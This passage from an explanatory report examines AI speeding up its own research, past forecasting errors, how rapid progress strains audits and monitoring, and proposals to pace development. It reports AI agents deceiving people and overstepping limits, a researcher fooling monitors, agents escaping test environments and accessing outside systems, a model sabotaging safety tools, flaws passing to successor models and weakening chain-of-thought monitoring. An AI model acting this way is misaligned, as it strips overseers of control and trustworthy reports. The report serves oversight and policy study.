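Some of the milestones that participants named have since been reached, or nearly so. One participant suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, then perhaps five doublings away, and the best models are now at about that level. Another suggested watching for a tenfold uplift to AI researchers. Anthropic's staff now informally report an uplift of about twelvefold, though that is probably a large overestimate. Neither development has settled the argument, because a sceptic can accept that models complete long coding tasks and that staff report large uplifts without expecting an intelligence explosion.

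### The case against a sharp acceleration

Anthropic's June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement drew criticism from outside the industry. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who considers the growth in AI-written code a sign that the technology is helpful, not "a great leap". He expects progress to continue but is unsure whether it will speed up. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train". Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing days before the report, so it had an interest in making its technology sound important.

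Giansiracusa is right that the amount of code is poor evidence of faster progress. But the suspicion of hype has weakened since June, because METR found a larger acceleration than Anthropic had publicly admitted. A company that only wanted to impress investors would probably have published the higher figure, although Anthropic also had a reason to stay below the threshold in its own safety policy.

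*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption takes time because organisations have to change how they work, and because mistakes in areas such as medicine can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. This is a strong argument against expecting sudden economic change as soon as models improve. It is a weaker argument against a software-driven intelligence explosion, because AI companies can use the tools they build immediately, without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Even so, some of their research depends on slow feedback from the real world.

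Even if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, this could be a single step up to a faster but steady pace. The industry had a similar speed-up in 2024, probably because human researchers had found a better way to train models, and no intelligence explosion followed. AI may now be using up the research tasks with measurable targets, where it is strongest, while people still have to choose the research directions. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself. Longer lead times for data centres should also eventually slow the growth of compute. One of Anthropic's own scenarios is that the trend stalls.

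This seems to be the strongest case against an explosion, because it fits nearly all the published measurements. Its main weakness is the assumption that AI's progress in research judgment will slow down soon. So far, AI has kept taking over kinds of work that people recently had to do, and models have also been getting better at choosing the next research step.

### What past forecasts got wrong

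Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that they were mostly too conservative. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who assumed that events the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast fairly well.

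Several forecasts, including Todd's own, were too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

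The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the seven by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

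By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August and marked four as misses. These included Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then. The scorecard deliberately collects the most publicized predictions, which are usually bold and have early deadlines, and it counts those that come true late as misses. At Anthropic, AI was writing more than 80% of the merged code by May 2026, so Amodei's forecast looks premature rather than absurd, at least for that company.

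The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Overall, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well, so it is risky to conclude that one group is better. However, the questions covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear war as well as AI.

Todd attributes many of the misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. The forecasters who did best expected it to continue, which supports taking trends seriously. But the results don't show whether a trend will accelerate, so a good record on benchmarks and revenue may be weak evidence about an intelligence explosion. Someone could have predicted every one of these results correctly while believing that AI would never speed up its own development.

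Most forecasters who expected rapid progress also expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Predicting benchmark results is a different skill from predicting the effects of AI progress. Forecasts of those effects can differ widely. In METR's pilot study, experts thought extreme events, such as a doubling of world energy use within a year, were far more likely than superforecasters did, even when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

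AI forecasters don't solve this problem yet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that nobody knows how much worse they get on less traditional ones. Questions about an intelligence explosion are among the least traditional, because there are no past cases to learn from.

The forecasts most relevant to an intelligence explosion are those of AI's effect on the speed of research, and few of them have been tested. One that has is the AI Futures Project's August forecast, which was much too low after three months if METR is right. That counts against confident predictions of slow change, and also against the group's newer dates, because the group doesn't yet know why its model was wrong.

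### What 2027 could settle

If the AI Futures Project is right, at least one company should be able to do its research without human researchers by the end of 2027. OpenAI's target and the trend that Chan and colleagues extend would allow this in 2028. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development on its own, and outsiders could follow that share. If it approaches 100% during 2027, the early dates will look plausible. If it levels off at around half, the sceptics' view that people still do the essential part of the work will look much more plausible.

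Progress that became two or three times faster and then stayed at that pace would fit a one-time speedup. An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating because of AI's contribution. METR could test for this by repeating the assessment it did at Anthropic, preferably at several companies and with more of the evidence public. A company whose progress kept accelerating while its compute stayed nearly constant would provide the clearest evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

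Higher scores on coding and mathematics would fit both views. Sceptics would find it harder to explain models that chose better research directions than experienced researchers did in ordinary work, including when the researchers chose well. If the models still lost most of these comparisons at the end of 2027, a superhuman AI researcher would probably not be close.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies won't deliberately slow down, so a missed date may be hard to interpret if they do. But the slowdowns announced so far are small. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, which could not explain a forecast that is wrong by a year. Secrecy could be a larger problem, because half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable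 of AI research for internal use. If so, the public might learn whether a forecast was right only well after 2027.

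## Why rapid change makes oversight harder

People can't oversee an AI system until they know what it does. Company safety staff, outside auditors and governments need weeks, months or sometimes years to find out, and much of that work doesn't go faster just because AI development does.

### Assessments expire

Suppose an audit takes eight weeks and starts the day a company deploys a new model. If the company releases a new version every 16 weeks, it uses each model for eight weeks without the audit's findings and has another eight weeks to act on them. If it releases one every six weeks, it replaces each model two weeks before the report appears, so even a flawless audit describes a model that is no longer in use.

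The abilities they are studying also grow in the meantime:

growth during the audit = 2^(length of audit / doubling time)

Over eight weeks, a capability that doubles every four months grows about 1.4-fold, and one that doubles every month grows about 3.6-fold. This difference matters most for safety margins. Suppose auditors publish their report eight weeks after testing a model, and the tests showed a quarter of the ability they would consider dangerous, or two doublings below the dangerous level. The company's models would reach that level about six months after the report if the ability doubles every four months, but less than a week after it if the ability doubles every month.

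Real assessments already lag behind new models. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview a month earlier. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. That was 16 weeks after the July date, and Mowshowitz mentions that a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, already had a system card by late September.

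Anthropic's risk reports come three to six months apart, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

In the spring, AI capabilities may have advanced too quickly for an audit to keep up. An eight-week audit of Opus 4.6 that began on its release date would have ended five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the jump in benchmark scores between the two models into about 2.9 doublings of time horizon, from 12 hours to 87. That is a sevenfold increase in two months, while doubling every month would have produced only a fourfold increase. However, the 87-hour figure is an extrapolation. METR measured "at least" 16 hours, which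 is close to the limit of what its tasks could measure.

Longer tests also take longer to build. Timing a person on an 87-hour task takes more than two working weeks. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are already getting harder to measure. Faster progress leaves less time to develop new tests.

The best counterargument is that auditors can reuse their tools and concentrate on what has changed since the last version. METR favours assessing a whole company periodically over assessing one model when it goes on sale. Building on earlier audits works well when each version resembles the last, but it helps much less after a large change, when auditors most need to know whether their old conclusions still apply.

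### Reviewers fall behind and lose practice

Anthropic's human reviewers have become a bottleneck because they have eight times as much code to check. A company in this position can let the queue grow, which keeps reviews thorough but slows development, or it can have people review less closely, which competition makes more tempting. If total review hours stayed the same, reviewers would spend an eighth as much time on each line.

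The volume of code changes is also growing outside the AI companies. Anthropic reports that GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software, received about a billion code changes in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026.

Reviewers may also get worse at reviewing over time. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it once AI code is as good as theirs. In the company's June account, one employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI research could lose the opportunity and expertise to find and fix problems.

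Colleagues also ask each other for less help. A third employee said that small requests, such as getting a script to run, used to create "a little mutual awareness". Those requests now go to Claude, so fewer people probably know what their colleagues are working on. This evidence is anecdotal, and the company chose the quotations. Nobody at Anthropic has shown that its engineers now miss more errors than they used to.

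Most programmers never read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and they keep control of their work because the compiler follows fixed rules and makes few mistakes. They can't rely on an AI agent in the same way, because it may misreport its results. Automated review is better than leaving the agent's work unchecked, but Claude's reviewer would have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot website.

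### The strongest systems work out of sight

Companies use new models internally before outsiders get access, so the public can misjudge how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace of progress had otherwise not changed. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that conclusion much harder to defend.

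METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest attempt so far to examine the agents that AI companies use internally. It covers agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text that a model writes while it works through a problem. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

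METR assessed whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. The agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

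On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. However, it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

The companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Those notes correspond to a model's chain of thought, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

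METR judged that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR published its findings in May, about nine weeks after the assessment ended, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

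The four companies could not veto the report, but they could remove non-public details, and any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered poorly supported and not especially relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. The report's conclusions are still the best evidence available, because no other outsider had comparable access to all four companies.

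Other reviews allow outsiders less independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use its veto or redact anything, and METR expects different terms in future.

Keeping a new model internal means fewer people can misuse it, and it gives the staff who know the model best time to find its faults. It doesn't stop the model from misbehaving on its own, though, and the staff may be using it to build its successor during the same months.

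### Monitoring that depends on written reasoning

METR's more reassuring findings about monitoring assumed that models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. In September 2026, about six months after METR's assessment, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki warned in *An Alien Mind* that this assumption was becoming less dependable.

Pachocki's broader subject is alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. It has two parts, getting the system to pursue the goal people give it and getting it to hold to good principles when instructions conflict or a situation is unfamiliar. The second is harder because more capable models face situations less and less like their training, and developers can't be sure how they will behave there.

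Developers have two main ways to train for this. They can grade a model's behaviour against written principles, which works well on average but depends on the training having covered situations similar enough to those the model later faces. Or they can build on the good behaviour the model learned from text in pretraining. That behaviour can weaken if the developer trains the model heavily on difficult goals, because the model may learn to distort reasonable-sounding arguments to justify whatever achieves the goal.

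Since nobody has a satisfactory theory of how such training generalises, OpenAI depends heavily on checking the results. Its main method is to read the chain of thought. During training, the company rewards the outcome and leaves the reasoning ungraded, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki gives three reasons why this is becoming less reliable:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise many of those messages.
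- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing out any reasoning at all.

Pachocki cites internal evaluations but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline is. The warning is still fairly credible, because an executive has little obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of the company's main safety check. METR examined earlier models, so the warning doesn't contradict it. If both are right, one of the more reassuring findings from the spring had weakened by autumn.

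The best reply comes from the same essay, in which Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki also hopes to strengthen monitoring by giving the monitors direct access to a model's internal activity. Alignment is therefore improving, but it may not outpace general ability by enough. Pachocki believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

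### A flaw can pass to a successor

Suppose a model has learned to pass programming tests by exploiting gaps in them, and a company has it write the tests for the next model. The new tests may have the same kinds of gaps, and training would then reward the next model for exploiting them too. This could happen without the first model intending it, but a model with aims of its own might do it on purpose. Chan and colleagues are describing the deliberate case when they warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. Anthropic similarly worries that misalignment, which is rare today, could become more common and less well understood as models build their successors.

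Rapid change makes oversight harder because companies hand work to new models more often, and a serious flaw can slip through at each handover. If the chance of that is 5% per handover, the chance of it happening at least once in a year is about 10% with two handovers and about 34% with eight. The real risk might rise less than that if the changes between versions were smaller, since people would have less to check each time.

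Chan and colleagues and Anthropic argue that such inheritance could happen, but neither describes a case in which it has. The closest evidence here concerns single models. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* covers a November 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers trained an experimental model in real coding environments used to develop Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. Such a model could plausibly damage the checks on its successor. The study supports the claim that a model can develop this behaviour, but not that it can pass it on, because the model built no successor.

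Corrections can also carry over from one model to the next. A company that finds a flaw can train against it and test the next model for it, and a better-aligned model should be more trustworthy when it helps build its successor. Anthropic considers it possible that models would find new solutions to the alignment problem, or be wise enough to stop development if they couldn't. But all of this works only for flaws that somebody notices, ideally before the successor is finished.

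### Problems come to light late

Some AI failures are obvious, but subtler ones can go unnoticed for months. Kahn (2026) describes an obvious failure in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*: OpenAI paused some training after a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the harm was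 small.

Some incidents become public without the company announcing them. In early September, Kahn reports, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which took place in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. That delay is the longest on record at Anthropic, and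 by the time it ended the company had released Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A 12-week delay in discovering a problem is a nuisance if new versions come every 16 weeks, because the company can still correct the model that caused it. If versions come every six weeks, the company learns of the problem two versions later. It then has to check whether the newer models share the fault and whether the old one helped build them.

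In the companies' defence, the worst failures are often the easiest to notice, and Anthropic reports that the website cases it has found so far had minimal effects. But a subtle fault in training data or in a grader would probably look more like the false tip than like an attack on another company. The delays also include both the time a company takes to notice a problem and the time it takes to tell anyone, and faster detection would shorten only the first.

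### Laws and elections keep their dates

Anthropic points out that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates", or reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Legislatures need time to hear objections and reach agreement, and courts need time to work out what a new law means. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does now, a law that took one year to pass would take effect after the equivalent of ten years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare their responses in advance because some legal and physical safeguards take years to set up.

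Slow institutions can also hold back the response to purely digital threats. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in important software. The difficulty then became repairing them fast enough, because every repair needs testing and the organisations that use the software have to install it.

The slowness that delays laws about AI also protects people to some extent, because drug trials, safety approvals and purchasing rules delay AI products too. Anthropic therefore expects most people to experience change at the pace of these bottlenecks. This argument is good where someone outside the company has to agree before AI can have an effect, as in medicine. It doesn't apply much to cyberattacks or AI companies' own research, which don't need such approval.

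### What AI can do for oversight

AI can also do much of the checking. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 77 working years to get through the flagged ones. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is decent evidence that AI review can work at this scale, although a search can't show how many problems it missed.

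Faster AI can also make oversight faster, and AI can sometimes intervene before any harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

AI can speed up safety research too, as Claude agents did on the weak-to-strong supervision problem. Pachocki adds that safety research has often depended on general progress in AI. Monitoring chains of thought, for example, became possible only because developers had built models that reason at length. A company that stopped improving its models might therefore slow some of its safety work.

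These successes are mostly digital, and people or programs can check the results. It is fairly easy to tell whether a transcript shows internet access, but much harder to tell whether a model would keep its principles in a situation nobody has thought of yet, and no score measures that directly. An AI system that searches for better alignment methods might find ones that merely do well on the available tests. Chan and colleagues also consider using AI reliably for oversight an unsolved problem.

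In the physical world, defence can be slower than attack even if AI helps both equally. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of either, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both work at AI speed, though defence slows down when a person has to install the fix.

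Pachocki considers the need for such defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument has some force, since other developers may build dangerous systems regardless. But it supports building defensive tools more than it supports speed in general, and it holds only if the defending AI is trustworthy. OpenAI admits it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI".

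How much automation can speed up an audit depends on how much of the work people still have to do. Suppose an audit takes eight weeks, six for running tests and reading transcripts and two for interviewing staff, weighing the evidence and agreeing on what to publish. If AI does the testing and reading ten times faster, the audit takes 2.6 weeks. With a new version every six weeks, the report then comes out less than halfway through the model's use, instead of after its replacement. If new versions start coming every two weeks, the report will again come out too late, however fast the testing gets, because the human work alone takes two weeks. The auditors would then have to let AI weigh the evidence as well, or the company would have to wait for them before releasing the next version.

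## Proposals to measure and limit the pace

If a company had to wait for its auditors before releasing a model, the audit would limit how fast it could release models. Ord lists other limits that laws, industry standards or company policies could place on recursive self-improvement: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, a cap on how much capabilities may rise in a month, mandatory pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on particular methods. To enforce any of these, someone outside the research team has to know how fast the company is moving and how much of the work AI is doing.

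### What companies could report

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics. These cover the amount of automation, the pace of progress, and the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

| Metric | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Whether AI could do the work | Real research has vaguer goals, and test answers can leak into training data |
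| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Staged sabotage | How often monitors catch an AI told to sabotage research | An AI might behave differently without the instruction |
| Misalignment tests | How prone models are to cheating or sabotage | Models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour |
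| Compute efficiency | How much less compute a given score takes each year | The gains may come from larger training runs, not from AI's research |
| Staff surveys | Which tasks and teams AI speeds up | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How far AI influences training runs and deployment | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Company priorities can shift at the same time |
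| Defects in AI-made work | How many errors get past review | Checks designed for human errors may miss AI's |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI tries to undermine real research | The count leaves out successful concealment |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether a few people can now do most of the work | Companies may keep hiring until AI can do the last human tasks |
| Split of compute | Whether more compute goes to AI working inside the company | Customer demand and efficiency also change the split |
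| Compute's share of research spending | A shift in spending from people to machines | Larger training runs and chip prices have the same effect |
| List of AI permissions | What AI may do without human approval | Staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without looking |

Most of these figures are ambiguous on their own. If a company uses more compute to run its models internally, AI may be doing more of the research, or the company may just be growing. Growth is a poor explanation if internal use is also rising faster than customer use. Similarly, AI could safely take part in more high-stakes decisions if its work were reliable, but not if defects in that work were increasing.

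The surveys and tests can also compare safety research with capabilities research. If AI made the pretraining team three times as productive and the safety team one and a half times as productive, safety research would speed up but still fall behind capabilities research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour.

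Most of the metrics measure automation that has already happened, but the last steps may speed up research the most. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 95% of the research instantly, the remaining human work would limit the speed-up to 20-fold. At 99%, the limit would be 100-fold. A rise of four percentage points could therefore make research five times as fast, even though a chart of the automated share would appear to be levelling off.

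Companies would collect nearly all the figures themselves, and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration at the company, though nobody has shown that Anthropic did this to avoid regulation. Some figures are also commercially sensitive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect figures, possibly as industry totals, on compute use, research spending, subversion incidents and AI's part in major decisions.

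A breakdown of companies' research spending may be the most useful data to collect. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues say that estimating the returns to research effort requires knowing how companies divide this spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists currently have to use crude substitutes for this data.

Ord proposes that governments require companies to report their generation times (the time taken to go once around the feedback loop), especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If generation times fell from six months to four and then to two and a half, that would show that the loop itself was getting shorter, which a falling doubling time would not show.

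Generation time is hard to measure because it is unclear when a loop begins and ends. A company that starts pretraining one model while still post-training another, and then updates both several times, could honestly report a generation time of two months or a year. A workable rule might be to count from the day researchers start using a model to the day they start using the first model it helped build from the start of its development.

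OpenAI wants a law that requires companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It says it will keep publishing such data even without a law. But companies choose which figures to include in voluntary reports, and Chan and colleagues describe the current reports as incomplete and uneven.

### What the law requires about internal use

California's SB 53, from September 2025, comes closest to covering AI research automation. Large frontier developers must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But the law doesn't require them to report what share of their research is done by AI or how fast their models are improving.

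The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and New York passed its RAISE Act that December. Chan and colleagues conclude that current mandatory frameworks either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper by Kwon and Casper, identifies three gaps in how American and European rules cover AI systems that companies use internally. First, it is unclear whether the rules apply to some of these systems. Second, companies assess a system at one point in time but keep changing it. Third, regulators know far less about these systems than the companies do. The second gap gets worse as companies replace their internal models faster.

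Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluation before a company deploys a model internally, or place auditors inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar by keeping resident inspectors at nuclear power stations.

### Thresholds in the companies' own rules

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds for AI research automation, but they measure different things. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold depends on the resulting pace of progress, and the company crosses it when two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace take only one year. Google DeepMind's applies to models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

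OpenAI's 2025 framework has a "Critical" threshold for full automation of AI research. One way to reach it is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. This criterion is unusual in referring directly to the time between model versions.

The thresholds also differ in what they trigger. OpenAI has to apply stronger security at its High threshold and halt further development at its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security measures at its threshold.

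A threshold based on results is closer to what matters, but it is hard to tell when a company has crossed it. After METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, its estimates still ranged from well below to well above the threshold of 2. A threshold based on how much AI helps gives an earlier warning, but the company has to judge whether an AI system is as useful as a mid-career engineer. In both cases the company itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and it loses money if it decides that it has.

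### When a company restricts only one model

Rules that apply to one dangerous model may not slow research much, because a company can use its chips for other work. In an example OpenAI published, early evidence suggested on August 7, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and the company confined work on it to more secure research environments. In the following week, compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

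These percentages imply that the other models had been using almost three times as much compute as the Astra class. If Astra-class work used 100 units before, the rest used about 290. Astra-class work then lost 59 units and the rest gained 50, so the total fell by about 2%, from 390 to 381.

The figures cover only a week at one company, and researchers may learn less from experiments on weaker models. OpenAI also imposed the restriction for security, not to slow itself down. But a regulator that paused work on a company's best model could easily get the same result, with nearly all the chips still being used for AI research.

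OpenAI's earlier restriction had a much larger effect. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used to run training and then restored it with much tighter controls. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. This restriction applied to the shared infrastructure, so researchers couldn't avoid it by switching to another model.

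### Delays and waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that Anthropic and its competitors should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up, though progress would "still seem fast". A second essay, on November 30, announced two concrete steps.

The first was to delay the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

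The second step was an experimental waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei also wants a law that initially sets this wait at 60 to 90 days and lets an agency lengthen it considerably.

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the estimate probably understates the effect slightly. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and staff can keep running experiments with help from the previous model. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. If the new model would have made research 6% faster than the old one, for example, the loss would be 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.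 The delayed training run also starts with better algorithms from the additional six weeks of research.

A shorter wait can matter more if it applies to every model. In Lifland's median estimates, a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain.

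Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt, because a fixed wait slows research more when AI is improving faster. Suppose the speed-up that AI gives researchers doubles at regular intervals, and researchers always have to use a model that is some days old:

share of the possible speed-up = 2^(−wait / doubling time)

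If the doubling time is four months, a 60-day wait leaves researchers with about 71% of the speed-up the newest model could give them. If it fell to one month, they would have only 25%. A 14-day wait would leave them with 92% at a four-month doubling time and 72% at a one-month doubling time. These figures are only a rough guide, since the wait would itself lengthen the doubling time.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In this model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, but both delays are shorter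 than that.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) harshly criticises the 14-day wait. Häggström assumes that a rapid acceleration might last for six more generations of Claude, and six 14-day waits add up to only 12 weeks. The criticism is fair if the wait is meant to make an intelligence explosion safe. But Anthropic presents it as a small first step, and Lifland sees some value in practising the technique before longer waits become necessary.

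A waiting period also leaves a lot to the company's judgment. Lifland's estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but Anthropic's commitment covers only models that advance the frontier. A company that improves its models in many small steps could argue that no single step qualifies. Researchers may also use the new model for safety work during the wait, and some safety methods also make models more capable.

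Lifland would rather have governments limit how much compute a company may use for AI research. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this, since a limit on total research compute would have prevented the shift to other models. But an inspector would have to distinguish research from ordinary business, and the two are hard to tell apart because the same chips can be used to serve customers one minute and run an AI researcher the next.

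### A ceiling based on perplexity

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree on shared limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of a text. The calculation starts from the probability p that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, averaged over N fragments:

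loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave the right fragment a probability of one half every time would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

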